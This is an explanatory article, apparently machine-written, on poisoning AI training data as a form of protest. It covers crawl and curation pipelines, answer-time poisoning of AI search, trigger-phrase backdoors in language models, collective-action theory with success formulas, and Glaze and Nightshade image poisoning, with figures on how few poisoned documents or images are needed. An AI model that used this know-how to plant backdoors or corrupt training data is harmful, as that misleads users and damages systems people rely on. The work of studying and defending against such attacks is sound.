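# Sabotaging AI training data as protest, and what it means for safety

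## How AI training data is collected, and how protesters interfere with it

The generative AI systems behind chatbots and image generators learn from enormous collections of text, code and pictures, much of which developers copy from public websites. Some people who object to the copying, or to AI altogether, spoil this material in protest. Artists have altered their pictures to mislead image generators since 2023, and website owners feed nonsense to the programs that copy their pages. Since early 2026, organised campaigns have also published false text and faulty code for models to learn from.

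Training data poisoning means putting false, faulty or altered material where an AI developer will train on it, in order to change or worsen the model. Protest poisoning is training data poisoning done to express or act on a grievance against AI or its makers, rather than for profit, crime or state advantage. Whether it achieves anything depends largely on what happens to a web page after a company copies it and before a model trains on it, since most copied pages are never used for training.

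### From web page to model

Before a model can learn from a web page, a crawler has to find it. The page might be an illustrator's guide to mixing greens in watercolour, with a painting of a heron beside the text. A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies them, in this case for AI training or AI search. Some crawlers belong to AI companies. Another belongs to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to build many training datasets. Paris (2026) points out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

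Refusal is the simplest form of protest. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data so that a company cannot use it. An illustrator, for example, might take a page down or never post it. Blocking is a milder form of protest in which the page stays up for human readers, but the owner uses the site's robots.txt file, a public list of which crawlers may visit, to turn AI crawlers away. The file works only if crawler operators choose to honour it. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, promises to do so and runs three robots: one gathers training data, one indexes pages for search, and one fetches pages needed to answer users' questions. Blocking the training robot signals that the site's future material should stay out of Anthropic's training sets, but it doesn't affect copies that somebody archived earlier. Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic has also recognised a general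 "no AI training" signal, and Search Engine World reported in November that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, planned to follow.

About 13% of 668,523 websites sampled in September 2026 had robots.txt rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, though that figure seems to include rules that allow crawlers. Sites that block AI crawlers may lose readers. PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do* cites a January 2026 study from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School, in which total traffic fell by 23% for publishers that blocked AI crawlers.

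A crawler tarpit is software that acts at the same point by the opposite method, answering a crawler with an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time and bandwidth.

If the crawler copies the illustrator's page normally, however, it retrieves the page's code, with menus and other page elements mixed into the text. A curation pipeline, the sequence of steps that turns crawled pages into training data, begins by extracting the readable text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for the steps that follow. The Olmo 3 models are a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data along with the models.

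The team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Rule-based filters removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated text, and pages that weren't in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies cut the pool to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies, such as the same article under a different header, cut it to 9.8 billion. Deleting long passages that recurred across the collection left 9.7 billion. The team then used classifiers to sort the pages by topic and score them for quality, and drew more heavily on those that scored higher. The final mix held 3.15 billion web documents, which supplied 76% of its tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes).

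Roughly one document in eighty survived. The illustrator's odds are better than that, because much of what was removed was extra copies. A page that Common Crawl had captured thirty times could count thirty times at the start and once at the end. Newer pipelines remove a similar share. For Beam, a model that the company Reflection released in November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 245 billion raw pages, of which 97 billion remained after exact duplicates were removed. Non-English pages then went through a separate process. The English pages came to 111 trillion tokens before the later steps and 9.7 trillion after them.

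Poisoned text and code must travel this whole route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, break the chance of success into three factors:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{placed}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{placed}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, placed})$$

They were considering someone who plants comments on other people's websites, where the first factor is small. A protester who publishes on their own site can raise it to one, which leaves only the uncertainty about whether the page is captured and passes the filters. The filters mostly check form, and a page explaining that yellow and blue make red can be as neat and fluent as a correct one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Anti-AI in the Wild* that none of the four public pipelines they reproduced checked whether content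 was true.

The data that remains goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of mostly scraped data. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) after each batch of predictions. One page normally changes the weights very little. Web pages make up only 40% of Beam's pretraining mix, and code and scientific material supply nearly all the rest. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the report on another recent model, describes adding large amounts of synthetic text, which other models generate.

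Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses a smaller, selected dataset to shape how the model follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Developers write, generate or pick this data themselves, so protesters can seldom interfere with it. Image generators are the exception, because people fine-tune them on a single artist's work to copy that artist's style. Image cloaking is partly a defence against this. It changes an image's pixels so slightly that people barely notice, but a model misreads the image's style or content. An artist cloaks an image before uploading it, a crawler copies the altered file, and the cloaking takes effect only when someone trains a model on it.

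### The shortcut through AI search

A web page can also affect a chatbot's answer without being used in training. When a user asks a question, an AI search tool can look up web pages and give their text to the model along with the question, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Answer-time poisoning means planting false pages for such a tool to find.

In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (February 2026), the BBC reporter Thomas Germain described doing this with an article on his own website that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists, citing a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, though Claude was not fooled. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted the story under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but the tools almost certainly looked the page up rather than learning the claim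 in training. A page cannot get into a model's weights overnight. The main training run for the larger Olmo 3 model, for example, took about 47 days, and its web data stopped at the end of 2024, a year before the model's paper appeared. Germain also noticed that the tools seemed to take the claim more seriously after he added a line saying the page was not satire, as one would expect if they were looking it up afresh.

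The two routes, training and search, are easy to confuse partly because one crawl can supply both. OpenAI has separate crawlers for training and search, but if a site allows both, the company may use a single crawl for both purposes. OpenAI also warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to pages ChatGPT visits at a user's request. The difference between the routes matters most when somebody wants to undo the damage. A search tool can drop a false page, or the page's owner can correct it, but Graf and colleagues note that removing poison from pretraining may mean training the model again from scratch.

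How often protesters use each method is harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues searched 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 posts that proposed or discussed a concrete action against AI. They classed only 151 of these, or 4.6%, as data poisoning. In the communities devoted to arguing about AI, image cloaking alone accounted for 564 posts. Both numbers are rough, because the researchers counted most posts about Nightshade, an artists' tool that poisons image generators, as cloaking. Their keyword search also missed most posts about opting out, which rarely name a tool.

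### Three effects

Some interference only wastes resources. If the illustrator's site runs a tarpit, for example, a crawler might spend a weekend collecting 40,000 pages of scrambled sentences. Its operator pays for the bandwidth and storage, but if the filters then discard the pages, they don't affect any model.

General degradation means a model gets worse across many tasks. For example, thousands of sites might publish neat but wrong instructions for tasks ranging from mixing paint to sorting a list in Python, and the next model might make slightly more mistakes on all of them. This is hard to cause because sound pages far outnumber the bad ones. Ten thousand bad pages would be about one in 315,000 of the web documents in Olmo 3's final mix.

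A planted behaviour is narrower. For example, a few hundred pages might always place the phrase "heron at low tide" just before a burst of gibberish. The finished model would discuss herons sensibly until a user typed that phrase, and then it would produce gibberish. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A planted behaviour can also have no trigger, such as when a model has learned a single false claim about one company but is otherwise sound. Graf and colleagues note that backdoors have required surprisingly few documents in experiments, and that the size of the model has made little difference. This is probably partly because a made-up phrase appears nowhere else, so the rest of the training data contains nothing to counteract the planted association.

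The official terms divide these effects differently. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an "availability breakdown" as interference that disrupts people's timely and reliable access to a system, and lists poisoning the training set as one way to cause it. An "integrity violation" makes a system produce what the attacker wants, as a backdoor does. Zhang and colleagues use the two words in another way. They say that tarpits attack availability, because tarpits use up a crawler's time, and that services that generate poisoned text attack integrity. A claim that protesters have harmed an AI system's "availability" might therefore mean that they raised a crawler's bandwidth bill or that they ruined a model.

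### Three grievances

People who interfere with AI training have different complaints. One is that companies take people's work without consent or payment. For example, an illustrator might never have agreed to let anyone train on her drawing of a heron, and might earn nothing when an image generator produces herons in the same style.

Another complaint is the load that crawlers put on websites. When automated visitors request thousands of pages, a small site can slow down or its hosting bill can rise. Its owner may object to this without having any opinion about copyright. Anthropic says in its published rules that it aims for "minimal disruption" and, where it considers this appropriate, respects a robots.txt setting for a delay between its crawler's requests.

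The remaining grievance is with AI itself. Some protesters expect it to destroy jobs, damage society or, in the most extreme case, lead to human extinction. They would object to a model even if its makers had licensed all the text and respected every site's limits on crawling.

In practice, the complaints overlap. Zhang and colleagues list style mimicry, consent and loss of work among artists' concerns, but loss of work belongs with opposition to AI as such, since a licence fee for old paintings does not replace future commissions. The complaints are still worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. Payment and permission might satisfy an illustrator, and a slower crawler might satisfy the owner of a small site, but neither would mean much to someone who thinks the technology should not exist. A protester's choice of tool does not show which complaint they have, because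 the owner of a tarpit may have any or all of the three.

### Same method, different motive

Protesters did not invent these techniques, and others use them too. *What is AI data poisoning?*, by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, gives the examples of an attacker who corrupts an email filter so that it lets malicious links through and a foreign adversary that biases chatbots towards misinformation in a particular country. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) warns that models may absorb the output of troll farms, organisations that mass-produce false content for people to read. Graf and colleagues trained small models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, using pairs such as Citroën and Renault or Boeing and Airbus. A marketing department could have written the same text. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*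 presents Germain's trick as one that any business with an interest in the answer could use.

If 500 web pages falsely claim that a painting app destroys its users' files, whether they count as protest poisoning depends on the writers' motive. The pages are dishonest marketing if a rival firm wrote them, and extortion if the writer offers to take them down for a fee. They are protest poisoning if they come from artists who are angry that the app's maker trains AI on customers' drawings and who want the next model to learn the falsehood. A curation pipeline receives the same text in each case, and users who lose confidence in the app are equally misled. Only evidence from outside the pages can settle the motive, such as what the writers have said in public, who stands to gain, and whether the writers would stop if the company met their demand. This evidence can also mislead, because people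 can have mixed motives and a government could pose as a group of angry artists. A sincere grievance doesn't make the act lawful. The definition excludes people whose purpose is criminal, but it leaves open whether a protester has broken a law.

Several of these protests fall outside the definition of poisoning. Data strikes and blocks withhold material from a model without adding anything false. A tarpit doesn't count if its owner only wants to use up crawlers' resources, even if some of its pages end up in a training set. Answer-time poisoning doesn't count either, because it involves no training. Image cloaking is a borderline case, since an artist may only want to make their own pictures useless to imitators or may, with Nightshade, want to damage the model that learns from them. Poison Fountain clearly fits the definition. Since late 2025, this service has generated flawed text and code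 for website owners to pass on to AI crawlers.

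## False data and withheld data as protest before 2023

Poison Fountain had forerunners in the 2000s, when people worried more about companies keeping their search histories than about companies training on their work. The US Department of Justice had asked search companies for logs of what their users looked up. AOL, Yahoo and Microsoft complied, while Google withheld its logs. Daniel Howe, then a doctoral student in computer science at New York University, and Helen Nissenbaum, a professor there, responded by releasing the browser extension TrackMeNot in August 2006. They recount these events on the extension's website.

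### Fake searches and fake clicks

TrackMeNot sent fake searches to search engines in the background, ten or more an hour according to IAPP (2009), an association of privacy professionals. It took its search terms from the web and was meant to imitate how its user searched. If the user looked up a knee surgeon, that query would appear in the search engine's log among dozens about sailing knots, sourdough and car insurance, and someone reading the log couldn't be sure which were real.

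*Trackmenot* (Howe and Nissenbaum, 2009) reports more than 350,000 downloads of the tool, which hides a user's real search queries among decoys. EFF, a digital rights group, appreciated the intention but called the tool "wholly ineffective". In *Surveillance Countermeasures*, Howe recalls that some critics thought a search company might be able to use machine learning to separate the real queries from the decoys, and that others thought the tool wasteful or unethical. Its makers no longer maintain it.

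In 2014 Howe, Nissenbaum and Mushon Zer-Aviv launched AdNauseam, an ad-blocking browser extension that also clicks on the ads it hides. It sends the same request as a real click, but doesn't run any code that comes back, in case it is malicious. Some advertising networks therefore don't register the clicks, because they count a click only once their code has run. Advertisers generally pay for each click, so the fake ones waste their money as well as making the user's profile less accurate.

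In *Engineering Privacy and Protest*, Howe and Nissenbaum give two reasons for clicking on ads, even though blocking them would keep the user hidden. The first is that a blocker protects only the person who installs it, whereas false clicks make the pooled data less accurate and so also protect people who don't use AdNauseam. The second is that clicking, unlike hiding, is a way to protest.

The two aims conflict. If AdNauseam clicks on every ad, the company can easily spot the user and discard all of that user's clicks. It then can't profile the protester, but everyone else's data is unaffected. Occasional clicks are harder to detect and corrupt the pooled data more, but then the company doesn't know that anyone is protesting. Howe and Nissenbaum let users set the probability of a click anywhere from 0 to 100%.

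Google banned AdNauseam from the Chrome store in January 2017, after people had downloaded about 50,000 copies in six months, mostly from that store. It also blocked manual installation, which locked existing users out of their saved data. Google said that an extension must have a single clear purpose. It later objected by email that AdNauseam both blocked and hid ads, but it allowed other ad blockers that did the same. Google has also claimed that it can recognise false clicks, although Input's *Use these privacy tools against Google's invasive ad profiling* reports tests in which Google failed to filter out most of AdNauseam's. Those tests don't show that the clicks changed anyone's advertising profile, and AdNauseam's makers said they still needed a way to measure that effect.

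### Data as a bargaining chip

AdNauseam's makers hoped that with enough users they could force advertisers to change. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of this kind of pressure. Data leverage is the power people have over a company because its technology depends on data they produce. They can use this power by withholding data, poisoning it, or giving it to a competitor.

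A data strike needs a lot of people. Models improve more slowly as they get more data, so a company that already has plenty loses little when a few users leave. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* describes a simulation of film recommendations in which a strike by 30% of users could cut the system's accuracy by 50%. Strikers who want to remove old data also need a legal right to deletion, and that right does little if the company can keep a model it has already trained on the data. The US Federal Trade Commission provided a precedent for deleting models too in 2021, when it made a company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. Strikers also usually get worse service, because the company knows less about them.

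Poisoning can work with far fewer people. Vincent and colleagues cite experiments in which altering less than 1% of the training data, or 3% in another case, meaningfully changed a classifier (a model that sorts things into categories). But poisoning may take technical skill and close coordination, and participants could break computer misuse laws. The company also has every reason to look for the false data. If it finds and deletes the data, the poisoning "reduces" to a data strike, as happens when an advertising network discards an AdNauseam user's clicks. Poisoners might also offer the company an "antidote" in return for a concession. But the damage can spread beyond the company. Vincent and colleagues give the example of vandalising Wikipedia, which would harm its readers and every other organisation that uses it.

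Giving data to a competitor is the easiest of the three, since people can keep using the service they object to. It also suits small groups, because about 20% of a large system's users could bring a rival to roughly 80% of its best possible performance. It requires a rival worth helping and a practical way to move the data, such as a law that lets people download their own records. Better data may still not be enough if the rival lacks money or customers find switching troublesome.

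Real cases are hard to interpret. In January 2021 millions of people deleted their WhatsApp accounts after Facebook announced that it would share WhatsApp data with the rest of the company, and Facebook delayed the change. This is the clearest success MIT Technology Review mentions, but Facebook may have cared more about losing customers than about losing their data. Nicholas Vincent thought AdNauseam might have contributed to Google's decision in March 2021 to stop tracking individuals across the web, but said only Google could know.

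### How small a group can be

The framework left open how many people a campaign needs. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) answered this mathematically in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* for campaigns in which a group teaches a classifier to respond to a signal.

Suppose a freelancing platform trains a classifier to read résumés and predict which job suits each person. A group of freelancers wants it to choose "database administrator" whenever a résumé contains a certain unusual symbol, so they add the symbol to their own résumés and label themselves database administrators. The group's share of the training data is α. The group's success, S(α), is the probability that the trained classifier chooses "database administrator" for an ordinary résumé once somebody adds the symbol to it.

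Two other quantities matter. The first, ξ, is the proportion of ordinary résumés that already look as if they carry the signal. The second, Δ, measures how strongly those résumés point to some other label. If 60% of them belong to software developers and 10% to database administrators, Δ is 0.5. (Where the gap varies, Δ is the largest one.) For a firm that trains the best possible classifier on its data, the guarantee is:

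$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi\,\Delta$$

The reasoning is close to counting votes. Given a résumé with the symbol, the classifier picks the label that most often accompanied the symbol in training. The group's résumés all pair the symbol with the target label. The other résumés make up a share of 1 − α, but only a fraction ξ of them carry the symbol, and those weaken the group's effect only as far as they favour a different label.

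Rearranging the formula gives the size of group that can count on 90% success. With Δ at 0.5 and 25,000 résumés in the training data, the numbers are:

| Ordinary résumés with the signal | Share the group needs | Résumés |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 33% | about 8,300 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.8% | about 1,190 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | about 125 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | about 13 |

So a small group can succeed if it picks a rare enough signal. The guarantee is weaker when the classifier is imperfect. Hardt and colleagues corrected that part of their analysis in August 2024.

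They tested the theory on 29,783 real résumés from a freelancing platform, using a small language model and more than 2,000 training runs. The group inserted a rarely used dash after every twentieth word and changed the labels on its résumés. It could reliably control the model's top prediction by altering fewer than 125 résumés, well under 0.5% of the training data. The spacing of the dashes hardly mattered. As the theory predicts, more training made the model easier to steer, because it learned the planted pattern more thoroughly along with the rest of the data.

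The group did worse when it could change only the text. People who already had the target label added the dash, and about 10% of them had to take part, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset depending on the job. Even then, the model included the target among its predictions but didn't consistently rank it first. Someone who publishes a web page for a language model to learn from is in a stronger position than these freelancers, because they write both the signal and the text that the model learns to predict after it.

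If no ordinary résumé carries the signal, ξ is zero, and the formula guarantees complete success for a group of any size, even one person. That result is unrealistic because the theory assumes unlimited data and a perfect learner. A real model needs repeated examples of a pattern to learn it. In a 2025 experiment, it took about 250 documents to plant a backdoor in language models. The theory also assumes that the firm trains on whatever it receives, but a firm that noticed a strange dash after every twentieth word could remove it.

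Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, found that a group's success also depends on which learning algorithm the firm uses. Differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, can hinder the group.

### Rival groups and careless members

Hardt and colleagues considered a single group whose members all follow instructions, but protesters are rarely that coordinated. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups at once. They found that groups with a success rate of nearly 100% on their own could fall to almost 25% when both acted.

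Some of the conflicts would have been hard to foresee. In one test, the groups had different target jobs and used different symbols, neither of which appeared in ordinary résumés. They still interfered with each other, apparently because the software that splits text into tokens treated the two symbols as the same. Groups that used different symbols but had the same target job did not interfere with each other.

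*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) added this rivalry to the formula. Suppose a group has 1% of the data, rivals with other targets have 4%, and a tenth of the rivals' data carries the group's signal. With the best possible classifier, the rivals reduce the group's guarantee by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, or 40 percentage points. Allies with the same target don't reduce it, but they add very little. A later version, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), allows for limited data and lets each group calculate its guarantee while knowing only part of what the others are doing.

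A group's own members can harm it as much as its rivals can. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had some participants use the wrong symbol and a random label. In a group with 0.5% of the data, enough of these mistakes cut success from nearly 100% to below 60%. A group half that size with 10% of its members making mistakes did better than the larger group with 40%. The experiment used 20,000 training résumés, so the groups had about 50 and 100 members, and 45 correct résumés with 5 incorrect ones worked better than 60 with 40. The incorrect résumés evidently reduced the group's success, probably because they linked similar-looking symbols to the wrong jobs. Mistakes in the symbol alone did much less damage at this size.

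### Making a model worse for everyone

All these groups wanted the model to work, but in their favour. A freelancer gains nothing from a high rating if the classifier is so bad that clients stop trusting it. Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which a group added one song to its playlists so that a music service would recommend it more often. The song gained recommendations, and other users' recommendations stayed largely the same.

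Someone who opposes AI itself may instead want a model that performs badly for everyone. The study of two rival groups calls such people "broad based demoters" but leaves them out of its experiments. Its theory wasn't built for them, but applying it anyway gives a rough sense of how much harder their task is. Ordinary questions are common, unlike a rare signal, so ξ is close to 1. With Δ still at 0.5, the group would need about 83% of the data to be sure of imposing its own answer 90% of the time. A group that only wanted the model to make more mistakes would need less, but the formula doesn't give the amount.

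Recruitment is harder too. Hardt and colleagues borrow a model from economics in which joining a group has a cost, c, and people who stay out still enjoy a fraction, γ, of whatever the group achieves. For a self-interested person, joining pays only if:

$$S(\alpha) > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

If the burden of joining equals 20% of the benefit of success, and outsiders get half that benefit, the group needs a success rate above 40% before it can attract members this way. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, the threshold rises to an impossible 200%. When a protest makes a model worse for everyone, outsiders who wanted that result get the whole benefit, so by this calculation nobody would join. People who do take part must get something else from it, such as the chance to protest that Howe and Nissenbaum built into AdNauseam.

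## Glaze and Nightshade: artists' tools from 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 a computer science laboratory at the University of Chicago released Glaze, a free program that disguises artists' pictures before they are posted, making their style harder for image generators to copy. Artists who use it can hope for a more personal benefit than AdNauseam gave its users, so each has a reason to use it whether or not anyone else does. In January 2024 the same laboratory released Nightshade, which damages image generators trained on pictures without permission, so any benefit goes to artists in general.

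### What artists objected to

The laboratory took up the problem after hearing from Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy illustrator. In 2022 she asked the researchers whether the laboratory's earlier program Fawkes, which disguises photographs of faces from facial recognition, would also work on her art. It wouldn't, but she told them about an online meeting of artists, which the computer scientist Ben Zhao joined. According to Communications of the ACM, more than 500 artists were on the call.

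One speaker was Greg Rutkowski, who has painted for the game Dungeons & Dragons. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) recounts that fans had told him people were typing his name into image generators. When he searched for himself online, he found AI-generated pictures with his name on them. Karla Ortiz, the artist who hosted the meeting, told Zhao she would love a tool that produced bananas whenever somebody used her name as a prompt.

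Typing an artist's name into an image generator copies their style only if they are as well known as Rutkowski, whose labelled pictures are common in the training data. To copy anyone else, an imitator fine-tunes a model on that artist's work. This takes about 20 pictures and under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card, according to *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023). A Reddit user did this with the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and gave the model away.

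Shan and colleagues also surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them full-time or freelance artists. Of the respondents, 97% expected AI imitation to make some artists' jobs less secure. Of those who posted their work online, 53% had cut back or expected to, and over half of that group thought doing so would seriously harm their careers. The researchers were surprised that many objected less to AI art itself than to companies taking pictures without permission or payment. One participant would have had "no problem" with a system in which artists gave permission and were paid. These figures probably overstate how concerned artists are in general, because the researchers recruited through the networks of artists who were already campaigning.

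There is some evidence that artists did post less. Porres and Gomez-Villa (2024), in *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice*, sampled 250 artists with large followings on two art websites and found that established artists' uploads fell between 2021 and late 2023, while newcomers' uploads rose. But they defined established artists as those who had posted before 2022 and newcomers as those who hadn't. Some established artists would have stopped posting anyway, and newcomers' uploads could only rise because they started from zero.

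### How Glaze disguises a style

Before an image generator learns from a picture, software called a feature extractor turns the picture into a set of numbers, its features, which record such things as shapes, colours and brushwork. The generator then learns which features go with which words. Two pictures can look the same to a person but have quite different features, and Glaze exploits this.

Suppose the illustrator from earlier wants to protect her watercolour of a heron. Glaze first compares her work with a public collection of art and picks a target style at random from those that are moderately far from hers. If the target were too close to her own style, nobody would notice the difference in the imitations. Say it picks Van Gogh's oil paintings. It then uses an AI model to repaint the heron in that style, as a private copy that nobody will see. Finally, it makes small changes to the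 original watercolour until the features of the watercolour resemble those of the repainted copy. In symbols, it looks for the change δ that solves:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < p$$

Here x is the watercolour, T is the target style, Ω(x, T) is the repainted copy, and Φ is the feature extractor. Dist is the distance between two sets of features, and p caps how different the picture may look, using a standard measure of the differences people notice. The 500-step search took about a minute per picture on a good graphics card and seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

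The repainted copy solves a problem that Fawkes could not. Nobody can say exactly which features make up a style, and a program that shifts every feature uses most of the visible change it is allowed on shapes and positions. The original heron and the repainted one stand in the same pose in the same reeds, so their features differ mostly in style. If an imitator later fine-tunes a model on 20 of the illustrator's cloaked pictures and asks for a fox in her style, the fox should come out in thick strokes of oil paint.

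The survey respondents also compared four imitations with four of the artist's real pictures and rated how well Glaze had protected the style. With the alteration level, p, set at 0.05, about 93% rated the protection successful. When the imitator had trained on uncloaked art, only about 5% did, which suggests that the raters weren't simply favoring a tool they wanted to succeed. More than 92% said they would be willing to post pictures altered at the 0.05 level. A third would have accepted a level four times as high, where the changes are easy to see.

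Glaze still worked under less favourable conditions. When the artist had cloaked only a quarter of the pictures the imitator used, 87% of raters judged the protection successful. The team also uploaded pictures to Scenario, a commercial service that trained custom models to imitate a style. They did not know what model or method Scenario used. Raters judged the protection successful over 92% of the time there, compared with about 7% for uncloaked pictures.

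The team acknowledged several limits. Imitators can use an established artist's old pictures, which other people already have. The cloak is more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. The team, which calls itself the Glaze Project, also warns on its website that Glaze does little for styles that base models (the general-purpose models that fine-tuning starts from) have already learned, such as impressionism or a popular kind of anime. And the team expected that somebody would eventually defeat Glaze. Soon after the release, Spawning, which runs a rival scheme for artists to opt out of training, reported in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that it seemed to have done so already. The Chicago researchers said in June 2023 that they had seen no successful attack.

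### Why a few poisoned pictures can be enough

Glaze is designed for cases where an imitator fine-tunes a model on one artist's work and much of that work is cloaked. It has little effect on a company training a base model on hundreds of millions of pictures. The laboratory developed Nightshade to counter that kind of training.

Attacks meant to worsen a classifier's overall performance had needed to corrupt about 20% of its training data, which for an image generator would mean many millions of pictures. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Nightshade* that a poisoner who targets one word at a time has far fewer clean pictures to counteract. They counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned pictures from the web. The word "dragon" appeared in 0.049% of the captions, or about 294,000. Adding captions with closely related words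 brought the total to about 624,000. More than 92% of nouns were rarer than "dragon", with under 240,000 captions each.

The crudest way to exploit this is to mislabel pictures. In The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023), Shawn Shan, who led the work as a doctoral student, gave the example of posting a photo of a cat with the description "a picture of a dog". A model trained on enough of these draws a cat when prompted for a dog. In the team's tests, this took 500 to 1,000 mislabeled pictures. An automatic check that compared each picture with its caption caught 89% of them.

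Nightshade leaves the caption true and alters the picture instead. Suppose Van Deun paints a dragon above a burning castle and tags it "dragon". The program picks something unrelated, say a teapot, and has an image generator produce a typical photo of one. It then changes her painting slightly to match the features of the teapot photo. Glaze uses nearly the same formula, but matches the features of a repainted copy of her own work. A person still sees a dragon, but a generator that trains on the altered painting receives the word "dragon" with the features of a teapot.

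One such painting makes little difference, but the poisoned pictures reinforce each other unusually well because they all shift the model towards the same typical teapot. Real pictures of dragons vary in colour, pose and medium, so their effects on the model partly cancel out. The caption check that caught most of the mislabelled photos caught only 47% of Nightshade's pictures, apparently because it relied on a different kind of feature extractor.

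The team tested Nightshade on Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest version of a popular image generator that anyone can download. They trained it further on 100,000 clean pictures plus some poisoned ones, then prompted it for the poisoned concept. With 50 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time. With 100, a classifier labeled 85% of the results as something other than the requested concept, and with 200 it labeled 96% that way, compared with under 8% for an unpoisoned model. The few correct results were often unusable too, such as a dog with six legs.

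These striking results come from a small update to a finished model. If dragons are about as common in the update's 100,000 clean pictures as in LAION-Aesthetic, roughly 100 of those pictures are related to dragons. A hundred poisoned pictures would then make up about half of the update's dragon-related material. The model had already learned from far more clean dragon pictures, but the update evidently overwrote much of that learning.

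Training from scratch is a harder test. When the team trained a smaller model this way on a million pictures, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, at about 2%. If the same ratio applied to all of LAION-Aesthetic, poisoning "dragon" would take about 12,500 pictures, which is far more than 100 but still only one in 48,000 of the whole collection.

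Later training on clean pictures weakened the effect slowly. An older version of Stable Diffusion, poisoned with 500 pictures, still gave wrong results 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean ones.

### From one word to the whole model

A developer who quietly replaced "dog" with "puppy" in users' requests wouldn't avoid much of the damage, because the poison spreads to words with similar meanings. After the team poisoned a concept in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 pictures, the model also failed 76% of the time on the five or so closest concepts and 69% on the next thirteen. The failure rate dropped to 22% for about fifty concepts further away, and to 5%, no worse than normal, for the remaining 1,900 or so.

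The damage can also spread to associated subjects. Poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled pictures requested in the style of Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy painter, even though the request didn't mention fantasy. Pictures requested in Van Gogh's style came out normally. This makes the attack less precise, since an artist who wants to protect one subject can't control which related subjects are also affected.

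The team then poisoned many unrelated concepts at once, with 100 pictures each. They measured how well the results matched the request (higher is better) and how far their quality was from that of real pictures (lower is better). The third column below assumes the team added the poison to the same 100,000 clean pictures as before.

| Concepts poisoned | Poisoned pictures | Share of the update | Match to request | Distance from real pictures |
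|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 20% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 33% | 0.21 | 47.4 |

Random noise would score 0.20 and 49.4, so the model with 500 poisoned concepts was close to useless. At 250 it did worse than an image generator from 2017. The damage was general, and even requests for "a person" or "a seashell", which nobody had attacked, came out badly. Damage this broad took a lot of poison. At 250 concepts, a fifth of the update was poisoned, about the share that earlier researchers had thought necessary. The model trained from scratch is better evidence for the team's case. It took 500 poisoned concepts to do similar damage, but those 50,000 pictures were only about 5% of its training data.

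### A shield and a price

Glaze and Nightshade both make invisible changes to pictures, but for different purposes. Glaze shields one artist's style from imitators, while Nightshade is meant to poison base models. When the Nightshade team tried to poison a base model with Glaze's method, they needed about 800 pictures for one concept, hardly better than plain mislabelling. Nightshade isn't designed to hide anyone's style. An imitator who fine-tunes on a poisoned painting of a dragon may get odd dragons but might still copy the brushwork.

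Nightshade's makers say they aim to make unlicensed pictures more expensive to train on, rather than to ruin anyone's model, according to a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024). If scraped pictures carry a risk, companies have more reason to pay artists for clean ones. The Week's *Nightshade* reported that Zhao compared the tool to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge.

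The team argued that artists had no other means of enforcement, since outsiders can't check whether a company has obeyed an opt-out list or a robots.txt file. In a statement quoted by Creative Bloq, the team added that only large developers have an incentive to comply, since a small company or a hobbyist has no reputation to lose.

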